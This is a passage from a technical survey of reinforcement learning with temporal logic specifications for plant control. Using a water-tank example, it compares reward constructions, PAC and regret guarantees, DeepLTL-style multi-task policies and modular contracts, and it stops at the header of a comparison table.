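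Under these conditions the best satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1, and a gamble like the one above cannot arise. The program gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and lets the policy reset the automaton (not the plant) to its first state for a penalty. With a large enough penalty, a policy that maximises the average reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. The required penalty again depends on the plant. One test used a penalty of 150, although 1 was enough in most of the others.

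| Construction | What the theorem establishes | What the engineer still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Added target state (Hahn and colleagues) | The policy most likely to reach the target has the highest satisfaction probability | A value of ζ close enough to 1 |
| Two discount factors | The return approaches the satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1 | A value of γ close enough to 1 |
| Logically constrained learning, eventual discounting | The best policy for the reward is best for the formula if the discount factor is suitable | The discount factor |
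| Average reward with a record of transitions (Le and colleagues) | The best policy for the reward is best for the formula, for every LTL formula | Very large memory, or exact knowledge of which transitions are possible |
| Average reward with resets (Kazemi and colleagues) | The same, for formulas that no beginning can spoil and plants without permanent damage | A large enough penalty |

The last method is attractive for plants mainly because it learns from one uninterrupted run. The methods with a target state or two discount factors normally restart the simulator from a good state at intervals, which is impossible with a distillation column. Kazemi and colleagues compared the three methods without restarts, trying 200 random combinations of training settings for each method on each test problem, with 10 million steps per combination. On many problems, no combination worked for the two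 older methods, while some combinations worked for their own method on every problem.

The newer method's advantage mostly disappeared when the older methods were allowed restarts and all the settings were tuned by hand. On a small grid problem, the newer method took 1 second, against 20 and 10 for the others. On a grid with 1,296 states, it took 16 seconds, against about 3 for each of the others. A team that trains entirely in a simulator therefore has less reason to choose it.

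The same paper also offers a way to account for energy use. Most of the time, the policy earns an ordinary reward, such as the negative of the energy used. At random times, the program switches to a mode that gives a lower reward on every step until the next accepting transition. Kazemi and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the resulting policy satisfies the formula and comes as close as desired to the best possible average reward. In seven small tests, it satisfied the formula with probability 1 and was nearly optimal on the ordinary reward. But GF delivered doesn't limit how rare deliveries may be, so if each delivery uses energy, the policy that uses the least energy will deliver as rarely as possible. A plant that uses this method therefore also needs deadlines, which are safety requirements that the theorem does not cover.

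### When rewards are too rare

A correct reward is useless if the learner never receives it. If reaching the first reward requires ten particular choices in a row between two actions, random exploration makes them about once in 1,024 attempts. If it requires twenty, random exploration succeeds about once in a million attempts.

A reward machine can give a reward for each stage of a task instead of only for its completion. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) trained a simulated robot to pick up a key and then open a door. Their machine had three states: no key, key, and door open. On a 12 × 12 grid, policies trained with the machine had a mean reward of 0.98, compared with 0.20 for the same algorithm without it. Each method had only five runs, and the spread of the results suggests that the plain algorithm succeeded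 in one and failed in four. On a 7 × 7 grid, the algorithm reached 0.97 both with and without the machine.

Intermediate rewards can also lead a policy to stop partway through a task. In a second experiment, a cart had to keep a pole upright while it moved first to region A and then to region B. The reward was 1 per step at the start, 2 after the cart had visited A, and 10 while it was in B. Some policies visited A but did not go on to B, and kept collecting 2 per step. They earned about 800 per episode, compared with about 3,000 for completing the task.

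Gómez Ruiz and colleagues fixed this with an STL formula that counts the cart as stuck if it stays on A's side of the track for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. The episode ended when the formula became true. All ten training runs then reached about 3,000. To write this formula, someone first had to watch what the failed policies did.

Using STL robustness as the reward gives every run a number, even one far from success, but that number depends on the past. For example, two runs may both have the tank at level 5 now, although one touched 8.9 an hour ago. If the level must never exceed 9, the robustness so far is at most 0.1 for that run and may be 4 for the other. The current state is the same in both, so a policy given only that state cannot distinguish them. Engineers can add recent history to the policy's input, but a long deadline then requires a long history.

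In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) replace the history with a list of clocks, one for each deadline still running. They tested this on five simulated control tasks, in which a cart or robot arm had to visit two regions in order, stay within safe limits, and return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. For comparison, they trained policies on robustness, giving them either up to 500 past readings or a network with its own memory. Without the 30-step deadline, the clock method satisfied the formula in essentially every test run after at most 400,000 training steps, and the alternatives matched it on only one of the five tasks. With the deadline, the alternatives did much worse, while the clock method remained at or near its best.

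The proof behind this method is narrower than the results suggest. A policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1, but the proof does not extend to a return of 0.9. Each new deadline takes half of the machine's remaining weight. If the labels are certain, the first request accounts for half of the reward and the tenth for about a thousandth, so a tank controller could miss every deadline after the tenth and lose almost none of the reward. The test tasks required only two visits, too few to expose this. The list of deadlines also has a fixed length, 50 in the experiments, and the machine treats any deadline that does not fit as missed.

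A differentiable simulator computes the next state and how that state would change if the action changed slightly. The learner can use this to improve the policy without first having to succeed by chance, but only if the reward also changes smoothly. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) therefore gives each basic statement a probability instead of a true-or-false value. For example, "Level ≤ 9" has probability 0.5 when the level is exactly 9, and the probability approaches 1 as the level falls. The automaton's state becomes a set of probabilities, so the reward varies smoothly with the action.

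The reward can be very rare. In their cart-and-pole task, the automaton has three states with 64 transitions each, and only one of those transitions gives a reward. Of the standard algorithms, SAC learned nothing useful in any of five runs of 100 million steps, and PPO failed in one of five. Two algorithms that used the simulator's gradients reached returns above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, within 20 million steps. On a simulated four-legged robot, these two again came close to the best possible return, while the standard algorithms converged to worse policies.

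The improvement came from combining the gradients with the smooth reward. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin found that gradient-based algorithms trained on the ordinary reward mostly did worse than the standard algorithms, and that the smooth reward did not improve the standard algorithms.

A plant engineer would have to choose the smoothing carefully. With the standard curve and the tank's units, "level ≤ 9" has probability 0.982 at level 5, which gives a 1.8 per cent chance of a violation on every step. After 100 steps at that level, the calculated probability of no violation would be 16 per cent. A steeper curve fixes this but makes the gradient vanish except near the limit. The method also requires a simulator with smooth behaviour and continuous actions. The tank's pump is either on or off, so it does not meet this requirement without changes.

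### Recognising failure during training

A training curve shows the return, and a policy can have a high return while almost never satisfying the formula. For example, the earlier policy that breaks the level limits with probability 0.001 on each step has zero probability of satisfying the formula over an unlimited run. If every step without a violation is accepting, its return with the added target state and ζ = 0.99 is still 0.91, because a run reaches the target after about 100 accepting transitions and seldom fails before then. At ζ = 0.9999, its return is 0.09.

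If every policy carries some risk of violation on each step, as in most real plants, then every policy has zero probability of satisfying the specification over an unlimited run, and the theorem cannot be used to choose between them. ζ then sets how long the plant should run without a violation, about 1/(1 − ζ) accepting transitions. Engineers can choose it based on the time between inspections.

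To detect a misleading return, engineers can periodically pause training, run the policy without exploration, and evaluate the formula itself on the recorded runs. If the return is 0.9 but the formula holds in 40 per cent of runs, the problem is in the reward. Raising ζ or γ and retraining shows whether discounting caused the gap. If it did not, intermediate rewards may be the cause.

The opposite failure is a return that stays at zero because the automaton never makes an accepting transition. Longer training can help only if the cause is poor exploration, not if the formula contradicts itself or a programming error keeps a label such as "delivered" from ever becoming true. Engineers can distinguish these cases by having the plant's existing controller, or a person, operate the simulated plant with the same automaton. If this produces accepting transitions, the learner needs a denser reward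 or better starting states. If it produces none, the formula or the labels are the more likely cause.

Counting how often each transition of the automaton occurs takes one line of code. The counts can also show that the simulator never generates a request, since the count for the transition from Idle to Waiting would be zero.

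## What can be promised after a finite amount of training

When training stops, engineers want to know how far the learned policy is from the best one. The impossibility result of Yang and colleagues, mentioned at the start, shows that a PAC guarantee exists for an unknown plant if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps H is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "The level stays between 1 and 9 for the next 480 steps" is finitary, but G(1 ≤ level ≤ 9) and F delivered are not, because no fixed number of steps is always enough to decide them.

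Alur and colleagues published a narrower theorem in the same year, 2021. It shows that no PAC algorithm works for every safety requirement, which a single counterexample is enough to prove. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers each formula separately, so it also rules out a PAC algorithm for the tank's formula in particular.

### Two plants that produce the same data

Suppose the controller can fill the tank from either a north or a south supply line. Two plants are identical except that the faulty valve is on the north line in one and on the south line in the other. On each step that the controller uses the faulty line, the valve sticks and floods the tank with probability p. In either plant, a policy that uses only the sound line satisfies the level formula with probability 1.

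If no flood happens during training, the data look the same in both plants, so the algorithm cannot tell the plants apart. Customers keep drawing water, so any policy that stops the tank running dry must keep using at least one of the lines forever. In the plant where that line is faulty, a flood is eventually certain. The policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two plants therefore add up to at most 1, so a policy that almost always satisfies the specification in one plant almost never does in the other. Without a flood in the data, there is at least one plant in which the algorithm has at most an even chance of choosing well.

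The probability of seeing no flood in N steps is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep the probability of a bad policy below δ in both plants, the algorithm therefore needs

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

If p is 1 in 100,000, then 10,000 steps on the faulty line produce at least one flood with probability 9.5 per cent, and 300,000 steps produce one with probability 95 per cent. At one step per minute, that is a week and about seven months. The formula gives these minimum training times for δ = 0.05:

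| Probability of a flood per step | Fewest steps | At one step per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 | 1.6 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 230,000 | 160 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 23 million | 44 years |

The engineers do not know which row applies to them. Whatever number of steps they choose, a flood could be so rare that training for that many steps reveals nothing. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that the result holds however large an N the algorithm computes from the number of states and actions, ε and δ. It also holds when the algorithm can start the simulator in any state.

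Ordinary discounted rewards do not have this problem because rare events barely change the return. If a policy always uses that line, raising p from 0 to 1 in 100,000 lowers its satisfaction probability from 1 to 0. With a reward of 1 for every step before a flood, the same change lowers the return at γ = 0.99 by about 0.1 per cent.

Yang and colleagues' pair of plants uses the formula F h. One action leads to the goal h and another leads to a dead end, each with probability p per step. To extend the proof to other formulas, they look for a run that satisfies the formula by repeating a cycle forever but could turn into a violation after any number of repetitions. Alternatively, they look for a violating run that could still turn into a success. Every formula that is not finitary has a run of one of these kinds, so it is at least as hard to learn as F h.

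The researchers also tested 15 combinations of reward construction and learning algorithm, including the target-state and two-discount methods described earlier. For each of five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001, they trained the algorithms for between 10 and 100,000 steps and measured how often the result came within 0.1 of the best policy. At every value of p, this share rose from 0 to 1 with more training, but it rose later when p was smaller. The paper calls the growth in training steps exponential, although the minimum number of steps in its proof grows only in proportion to 1/p. The experiments used tiny plants, and the theorem doesn't depend on their results. They do show that the algorithms work and that the difficulty is knowing when to stop, since nobody training on a real plant knows which value of p applies.

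### What engineers would have to know

The most direct remedy is a lower limit on the probability of every possible transition. Engineers can then rule out hidden outcomes by trying each action often enough in each state. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, reaching 95 per cent confidence for the tank's 44 combinations of state and action takes about 30 million steps. That is half a minute in a simulator that runs a million steps per second and 57 years on the plant.

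Engineers can know the limit for a simulator because its probabilities are in the code. For the plant, maintenance records give rates for faults that have already occurred, but the limit must also cover faults that have not. If the cells are ten times narrower, each transition into one may be about ten times less likely, so a more accurate model of the level needs a lower limit and more training.

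Ashok and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for tasks that require reaching a goal. According to Yang and colleagues, the algorithm trains for a given time and then reports a policy and a bound on its distance from the best policy. The bound can be 1, which is uninformative, but the engineers can see when this happens.

Fu and Topcu's early PAC algorithm assumes that engineers know the structure of the plant, meaning which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. This is closer to what plant engineers have. In the example of the two supply lines, no training is needed, because the structure shows which line can flood the tank. But the structure is not enough when every option carries some risk. Suppose there are two ways to restart a pump, and each can either work or lock the pump out, but only after a long time. One works nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. The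 structure doesn't show which method is better, so the engineers must still wait for results, and Fu and Topcu's guarantee therefore also depends on a time horizon. The guarantee is invalid if the assumed structure omits even one real fault.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, ask instead how long the plant takes to show its long-run behaviour. Under any policy, a run on a finite MDP eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps visiting all of them. The recurrence time is the number of steps T within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state of such a set twice. It serves the same purpose as the mixing time that researchers use for average rewards. Given T, the algorithm assumes that any action it has tried too few times leads to certain success. It therefore explores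 the parts of the plant it knows least, and it stops once its current policy can no longer reach any of them within T steps.

The sample size grows only polynomially with T and the other inputs, but T is hard to supply. It has to cover every policy, including slow ones that no operator would run. A rare flood makes T longer, because a run on the faulty line doesn't show its long-run behaviour until the flood happens. Perez and colleagues give a formula that bounds T using the number of states and the smallest transition probability. With 5 states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 3.7 million steps. With the 66 states of the tank's product and a smallest probability of 0.01, it is about 10¹³⁴. The true recurrence time is probably far shorter, but the engineers would need another way to show that.

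The algorithm also needs very accurate estimates of the transition probabilities. For 66 states, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, it must learn each one to within 1 part in 6.6 million, and its policy is then within 0.06 of the best.

A bound on the length of runs is easier to get from a plant. Jothimurugan and colleagues list a method by Svoboda and colleagues that uses a statistical bound of this kind for goal-reaching tasks. Operators often know that a batch takes six hours or that a restart takes 200 steps on average. If successful restarts average 200 steps, at most 5 per cent of them can take more than 4,000, so engineers who stop each run at that point miss few successes. Such a bound helps with tasks that end, but not with keeping a tank within its limits for as long as it is in service.

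### Discounting the logic instead of the reward

Another way to get a guarantee is to change what the formula means. In the geometric LTL of Littman and colleagues, each temporal operator expires after a random number of steps, so "always" means "until the operator expires". Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, proved PAC guarantees for geometric LTL, reward machines with discounting, and the two-discount method at fixed settings.

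Their condition is that for any error ε there is a horizon H such that two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. With a single discount factor γ and scores scaled to between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 requires an H of about 460 steps at γ = 0.99 and 46,000 at γ = 0.9999. Plain LTL fails the condition because two runs can agree for any finite number of steps and still score 1 and 0.

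The drawback appears when the timer is short compared with the time between failures. Suppose the timer lasts 1,000 steps on average and the faulty supply line causes a flood on 1 step in 100,000. A policy that always uses the faulty line then scores 0.99, and one that always uses the sound line scores 1. An algorithm guaranteed to come within 0.05 of the best score may return either policy, so the guarantee can hold even if the tank floods. To make the two scores clearly different, the engineers must make the timer last about as long as the time between floods, so they again need a number they don't know.

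The reward constructions of the previous section have the same difficulty, since a PAC guarantee at fixed settings covers only the discounted objective. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, give better bounds on the settings that the original formula needs, but the bounds still depend on properties of the plant. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, called the existing methods with optimality guarantees impractical because the right settings are unclear and the methods need too many samples.

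### Regret guarantees

A PAC guarantee describes the policy at the end of training. Regret measures the loss along the way. If v* is the best satisfaction probability and vₖ that of the policy used in training episode k, the regret after K episodes is

R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K)

If the best policy succeeds with probability 0.98 and the policies used in the first 1,000 episodes average 0.88, the regret is 100, which means roughly 100 more failures than the best policy would have had. An algorithm is called regret-free if its average regret per episode, R(K)/K, shrinks to zero as the number of episodes K grows. The name is misleading because the total regret can keep growing.

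Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, present what they describe as the first algorithm of this kind for LTL. They first consider tasks that require reaching a goal while avoiding bad states. Before each episode, the algorithm uses the data so far to compute a range for every transition probability. It then picks the policy that would perform best under the most favourable values in those ranges, and runs it until that episode's deadline. For other formulas, the algorithm first determines which transitions are possible, then uses them to turn the formula into a task of the same type.

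They prove that the regret grows in proportion to the square root of K. In the example above, the regret would reach about 1,000 after 100,000 episodes, an average gap of 0.01 per episode. Cutting the average gap tenfold takes 100 times as many episodes.

The theorem applies to plants with finitely many states. It also assumes that every episode starts from the same state, which again rules out training on a distillation column. The engineers must also supply a lower bound on the transition probabilities, so the method does not overcome the impossibility result. Majumdar and colleagues tested the algorithm only on reach-and-avoid tasks on a grid, where it converged in fewer episodes than the PAC algorithm of Perez and colleagues.

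The method adds a stopping rule: engineers can end training once the proved bound on the average regret is low enough. That average covers all the policies used so far, and the last one could be worse. If the engineers pick one of those policies at random, its expected regret equals the average.

### Do deadlines solve the problem?

Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that finitary specifications are often enough in practice. Industrial tasks seem to suit them, since batches end and customers want deliveries by a certain time. But engineers must also limit the period of operation, for example to one eight-hour shift of 480 steps, because a deadline inside the formula does not limit the length of the run. The tank's rule G(request → X F[0,29] delivered) gives every delivery a deadline, but the outer G covers an unlimited run, so the rule is a safety requirement and the theorem still applies.

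Limiting each run to one shift restores the guarantee and makes the reward simple: 1 at the end of the shift if the run satisfied the formula, and 0 otherwise. The guarantee is possible because the algorithm does not have to learn about events that are too rare to matter much within one shift. If the faulty line floods with probability 1 in 100,000 per step, a flood happens in about 0.5 per cent of shifts. A policy that uses that line throughout is therefore still within 0.01 of the best, and the algorithm can meet the guarantee without discovering the fault. Over a year of such shifts, however, the probability of at least one flood is more than 99 per cent.

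This kind of guarantee suits a batch reactor that operators inspect and refill after every run, but it suits the tank less well because each shift starts at the level where the last one ended. A policy trained on single shifts may end a shift with the level at 1 and a request that arrived a minute earlier, and still score 1. The engineers would have to add a requirement for the final level and train from every state in which a shift can begin.

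The number of samples depends on the horizon and the size of the plant. Yang and colleagues cite an existing algorithm for which, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the following number of steps is enough:

(S·A·H³/ε² + S²·A·H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ)

S is the number of states in the product and A is the number of actions. When the second term dominates, doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by 16 and doubling the number of states multiplies it by 4. The tank's 22 states and the 32 states of its deadline automaton combine into up to 704 product states. For one shift, with ε and δ both 0.05, the bound is about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps, which would take about 100,000 years at a million steps per second.

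A simpler method does much better because the engineers already know the automaton and have to learn only the plant. Errors in the probabilities add up over 480 steps and can distort the algorithm's estimates for both the best policy and the one it chooses, so each error must be below about 0.05/960. If an action has at most six possible outcomes and the simulator can start in any state, standard statistical bounds give about 2 billion samples for each of the 44 combinations of state and action, or 90 billion in all. Collecting them would take about a day in the simulator and about 170,000 years on the real tank.

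Even this gives only a modest guarantee. If the best policy never fails, a policy within 0.05 of it may fail in one shift in 20, or about 55 times a year. To reduce that to once a year, the engineers need 3,000 times as many samples, and the simulator would run for more than eight years unless they spread the work over many machines. These are worst-case figures, and a learned policy is often much better than its guarantee. Testing one finished policy also takes far fewer runs than proving that training will find a good one.

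Only a simulator can supply so many samples, so the guarantee applies to the simulator, and no amount of training will reveal a faulty valve that is missing from it. The algorithms behind these guarantees keep a separate estimate for every state and action, so their theorems do not extend to the neural networks that most practical controllers use. Keeping separate estimates soon becomes impractical, because adding a second tank like the first raises the number of combinations from 44 to 1,936.

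## Training for large plants and long tasks

A second tank adds so many combinations because every state of one tank can occur with every state of the other. Ten tanks have about 3 × 10¹⁶ combinations of state and action. Twenty vehicles that can each be at any of 100 positions have 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ joint states. Forbidding two vehicles to share a position only reduces this to about 10³⁹, and also treating the vehicles as interchangeable still leaves 5 × 10²⁰. If each vehicle can stay put or move in one of four directions, the controller has 5²⁰ (about 10¹⁴) joint actions to choose from at every step.

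Long tasks add to the problem because they can need large automata. To specify reaching ten goals in any order, F g₁ ∧ F g₂ ∧ … ∧ F g₁₀, the automaton has to record which goals the run has already reached, so it needs one state for every subset of the ten, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. With a fixed order, 11 states would be enough.

Jackermeier and Abate (2024) note in *DeepLTL* that, in the worst case, the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. For example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 256 at n = 3 and about 4 billion at n = 5. They accept that their method will be unable to handle some formulas for this reason, although one of their complicated formulas, with 11 basic statements, needed only 656 states.

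Training a neural network may still succeed at these sizes, but without the PAC guarantees described in the previous section. Shields and certificates also have size limits.

### One policy for many formulas

A policy trained in the usual way works for only one automaton, so if customer priorities change every quarter, engineers have to retrain it each time. Jackermeier and Abate's method, DeepLTL, trains one policy to follow lists of steps and then applies it to new formulas without retraining.

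Each step names something to reach and something to avoid. For "serve customer A, then B, and leave C until both are done", the list is: reach a delivery to A while avoiding one to C, then reach a delivery to B while avoiding one to C. The method works as follows:

1. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a random list and gives it to the policy as an input. The reward is 1 for completing the list, −1 for doing something that the current step forbids, and 0 otherwise. The lists become harder as the policy improves.
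2. When engineers supply a new formula, the software builds its automaton and searches for every path to a loop that contains an accepting state. It converts each path into a list of steps, and cuts endless loops off after a few rounds.
3. A second network, trained alongside the policy to predict its return, scores each list from the plant's current state. The software picks the list with the highest score.
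4. The policy follows that list until the automaton changes state, and the software then chooses again.

Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL on a 7 × 7 grid of letters, a simulated robot driving among coloured zones, and a flat world with overlapping coloured regions. After 15 million training steps in each, the policies succeeded in 86 to 100 per cent of attempts on 16 formulas not seen in training. LTL2Action, an earlier method that gives the policy the formula itself, succeeded in 7 to 100 per cent of attempts on the same formulas.

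The policies also handled longer tasks than those in training. In the letter grid, the training lists had at most three steps, yet the policy visited 12 letters in a given order in 98 per cent of attempts. With six steps that each had a letter to avoid, it succeeded in 95 per cent. It succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts on the formula with 656 automaton states, but in only 82 per cent on a much shorter one. The shorter formula required it to reach one letter while avoiding five others, which covered 10 of the 49 squares, and then reach another. A short formula can therefore be harder to satisfy than one with a large automaton if it requires something difficult in a particular plant.

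Endless tasks are harder to score. For "FG blue" (eventually stay in a blue zone forever), the robot stayed in the zone for an average of 563 steps after committing to stay, about twice as long as with the best earlier method. But the automaton rejects any run in which the robot leaves after committing, however long it stayed.

DeepLTL comes with a theorem about satisfaction probability, but the theorem applies only to eventual discounting, which does not penalise waiting. Jackermeier and Abate trained with ordinary discounting because they wanted policies that finish quickly, and they acknowledge that such policies may not maximise the satisfaction probability. Even with eventual discounting, the theorem would not help much with the tank. It limits the shortfall in satisfaction probability, relative to the best policy, to 2 ln(1/γ) times the largest average number of accepting states that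 a policy can visit in runs that fail. With γ = 0.998, the value they used for the robot, and a tank that overflows after 1,000 accepting steps, this limit is about 4, which is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The only assurance for DeepLTL as trained is its measured success rate.

DeepLTL treats every combination of true statements as a separate symbol. With four statements a, b, c and d, the policy receives a step that requires a without c as a list of four combinations: a alone, a with b, a with d, and a with b and d. The later paper *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) replaces these lists with short formulas, here a ∧ ¬c, and uses a network that follows the formula's structure. A policy that has learned to achieve a and to achieve b can then use both skills for a ∧ b.

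They tested this on a chessboard where a white king had to reach squares attacked by certain black pieces while avoiding squares attacked by others. With five black pieces, the new policies succeeded in 74 to 99 per cent of attempts on seven sets of finite tasks, compared with 67 to 99 per cent for DeepLTL. On three sets of endless tasks, the new policies averaged 77 to 93 per cent, but the set with the lowest average had a standard deviation of 37 points over five training runs, so at least one run probably produced a policy that mostly failed. Success rates fell as the number of pieces to avoid rose from one to five.

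In a later paper with the same title, *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) let the later steps of a task influence how the policy carries out the current one. Their largest test was a simulated warehouse in which a robot moved crates and vases between regions. After 200 million training steps, the policies succeeded in 80 to 99 per cent of attempts on ten finite tasks, compared with 52 to 99 per cent for DeepLTL. In a separate test, the training tasks combined at most two statements, such as "the robot is carrying a crate" and "the robot is in region A", and the test tasks combined three. The new policies succeeded in 77 to 97 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 to 78 per cent for DeepLTL.

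Building the automaton was quick here, taking 0.35 seconds for a chain of two goals and 0.42 seconds for a chain of twelve. Searching for paths is a bigger problem when the goals can be reached in any order. Ten goals reached one at a time allow 10! orders, so the 1,024-state automaton has more than 3.6 million paths to score.

Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) write in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* that this search and the need to build the whole automaton first limit DeepLTL to relatively simple tasks. In their method, each automaton state consists of two formulas. One describes what remains of the task, and the other tracks the current round of any duty that recurs forever. Once the run reaches g₁, for example, the first formula lists only the other nine goals. The software passes both formulas to the policy. It computes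 each state only when the run reaches it, so a run that reaches the ten goals one at a time needs only 11 of the 1,024 states. Abate and colleagues report success on complex specifications where existing methods fail.

The policy also has no input for statements that did not exist during training, so a plant's engineers can change the priority among existing customers but must retrain the policy to add a new one. Deadlines are largely untested, since none of the evaluation formulas for DeepLTL or its 2026 successor contains one. The tank's 30-step delivery rule can turn into a path with 30 waiting states, ten times the length of the longest lists used in training on the letter grid. Engineers would probably have to replace the waiting states with a timer and give its value to the policy.

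### Splitting the task into stages

Engineers can also train a separate policy for each stage of a task and run them one after another. By the union bound, the probability that at least one stage fails is at most the sum of the stages' failure probabilities. If each of ten stages succeeds with probability 0.99, the whole task succeeds with probability at least 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.90. If failures were independent, the probability would be 0.904, so the bound is close. To guarantee a probability of 0.99 for the whole ten-stage task, each stage must succeed with probability 0.999. For a task with 100 stages, each must succeed with probability 0.9999.

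Published results are close to these figures, at least in small environments. DeepLTL's 98 per cent on 12 letters in a row corresponds to about 99.8 per cent per letter, and its 95 per cent on six steps with letters to avoid to 99.1 per cent per step.

The bound holds only if each stage's figure applies to every state in which the previous stage can end. Suppose one policy fills the tank to level 7 and another makes the delivery. Engineers measure 99.9 per cent for the delivery policy in tests that always start at level 7 with the pump off. If the filling policy sometimes stops at level 8 with the pump still running, that figure no longer applies to the real task. Retraining the filling policy can change where it stops, so engineers would then have to retest the delivery policy.

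Dividing a task into stages reduces the number of training samples needed, but each stage must be more accurate than the whole task, which offsets part of the saving. Under the PAC bound from the previous section, ten stages of 48 steps need about a sixtieth of the samples of one 480-step shift. For the tank, that is 1,800 years of simulation instead of 100,000. Testing the stages takes more runs than testing the whole task. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that one stage reaches a 99.9 per cent success rate takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or 30,000 for ten stages. Showing that the whole task reaches 99 per cent takes only 300 complete runs. The extra testing is worthwhile if many tasks reuse the same stages.

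Splitting the task into stages preserves a probability bound but not optimality, because the best way to finish one stage may leave the plant in a poor state to start the next. Similarly, a policy trained on single shifts may leave the tank nearly empty for the next shift.

To measure this effect, Jackermeier and colleagues built a robot environment in which all green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one, so it must go to green first to visit both colours. GenZ-LTL, a method by Guo and colleagues that pursues one subgoal at a time, succeeded in 51 per cent of attempts. DeepLTL reached 90 per cent and its successor 95 per cent, because both also give the policy the later steps.

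Safety rules can cause the same problem. In one of Jackermeier and Abate's tests, the robot had to reach a green or a yellow zone without first touching a blue one, and the layout made yellow the safer choice. GCRL-LTL, an earlier method that accounts for such rules only after picking a route, chose green and completed the task in 9 per cent of attempts, compared with 80 per cent for DeepLTL. Both layouts were designed to defeat methods that ignore later steps or safety rules, so the differences would be smaller in a plant whose stages hardly affect each other. On five tasks where the order mattered less, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 92 to 100 per cent of attempts, about the same as the 2026 method, and mostly finished sooner. These results relied on a hand-designed simplification of the sensor readings that didn't work in the warehouse.

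The number of policies can also become a problem. The automaton for ten goals in any order has 5,120 transitions that complete exactly one goal. Ten policies, one per goal, are enough if the same safety rules apply throughout, but more are needed if the rules change from stage to stage. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi call it impractical to train a different skill for every transition or a different policy for every safety rule (*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, 2025).

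Their own method trains one policy for all the stages of a formula and gives it the current goals and the automaton's state as inputs. When a run misses its goal, the program also stores a copy in which the place the robot reached counts as the goal, so failed runs produce rewards too. A second network predicts the smallest safety margin (measured as STL robustness) in the rest of the run. The policy selects only from actions for which this prediction stays above a limit.

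Manganaris and colleagues ran the method on a real robot arm with six joints, which had to reach goals inside a cluttered, cabinet-like space. Their argument that the policy will obey the safety rules depends on training having reached the optimum. In practice the networks' predictions contain errors, so this method too has a measured success rate but no guaranteed bound on it.

### Splitting the plant into modules

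If ten tanks share nothing, engineers can treat them as ten separate plants, which reduces the combinations of state and action to learn from 3 × 10¹⁶ to 440. The probability that all ten independent tanks meet their specifications is the product of their separate probabilities, so combining the best policy for each tank gives the best policy for the site. The union bound still applies, so guaranteeing 99 per cent for the site means guaranteeing 99.9 per cent for each tank.

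Real equipment usually shares resources. If one supply line can feed only three of the ten pumps at a time, whether one tank runs dry depends on the other nine. Engineers can still treat the tanks separately if they impose a contract, such as a rota that gives each pump three steps in every ten. Each controller then trains alone on a model with 220 states, one for each combination of the tank's 22 states and the rota's ten positions. The probability bound still holds if the contract is never broken, which engineers can ensure by building the rota into the pump controls. If the contract depends on learned behaviour, they must include the probability of each breach when they calculate the bound.

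The rota reduces performance somewhat because a tank with an urgent order cannot use a neighbour's idle slot. The site's policy is the best only among those that follow the rota, so a joint controller might do better.

Contracts can also be circular. Suppose tank A's controller stays within its limits at the next step if tank B's has done so up to now, and vice versa. If both start within their limits, neither can be the first to break them, so the reasoning is sound. The same argument fails for liveness. If A's contract requires it to release water to B after B has released some to A, and B's contract requires the reverse, both can satisfy their contracts forever without releasing any water. Deadlines help because they turn these liveness requirements into safety requirements.

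The number of vehicle pairs that could collide grows faster than the fleet. Twenty vehicles form 190 pairs. By the union bound, the probability of any collision during a shift stays below 1 per cent if the probability for each pair is below about 0.005 per cent.

Engineers can further reduce the number of samples they need by modelling the parts of the plant they already understand and learning only the rest. They know how the timer, the rota and the valve logic work. If the only unknown is what customers do, and customers don't react to the level or the pump, every recorded minute provides information about the same set of probabilities. The earlier estimate of 90 billion samples for one tank falls to about 2 billion, which is still nearly 4,000 years of plant data. The PAC guarantee still holds if the modelled parts are correct and customers really behave independently of the tank.

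This makes learning easier but does not make the best joint policy easier to compute. Even with every probability known exactly, ten tanks on one supply line have 22¹⁰ joint states, about 3 × 10¹³. Engineers therefore need the contracts even when they have a good model.

All the controllers can instead learn at the same time in a joint simulator. Each controller's environment then changes as the others learn, so the convergence theorems, which assume a fixed MDP, no longer apply. Training one controller at a time while the others stay fixed restores that assumption, but the fleet may still settle into a poor arrangement. For example, every vehicle may keep to the left of an aisle even though the loading bays are on the right, because no vehicle gains by changing sides alone.

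### How the tests compare with real plants

| System | What the controller operates | Statements or constraints | Length of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
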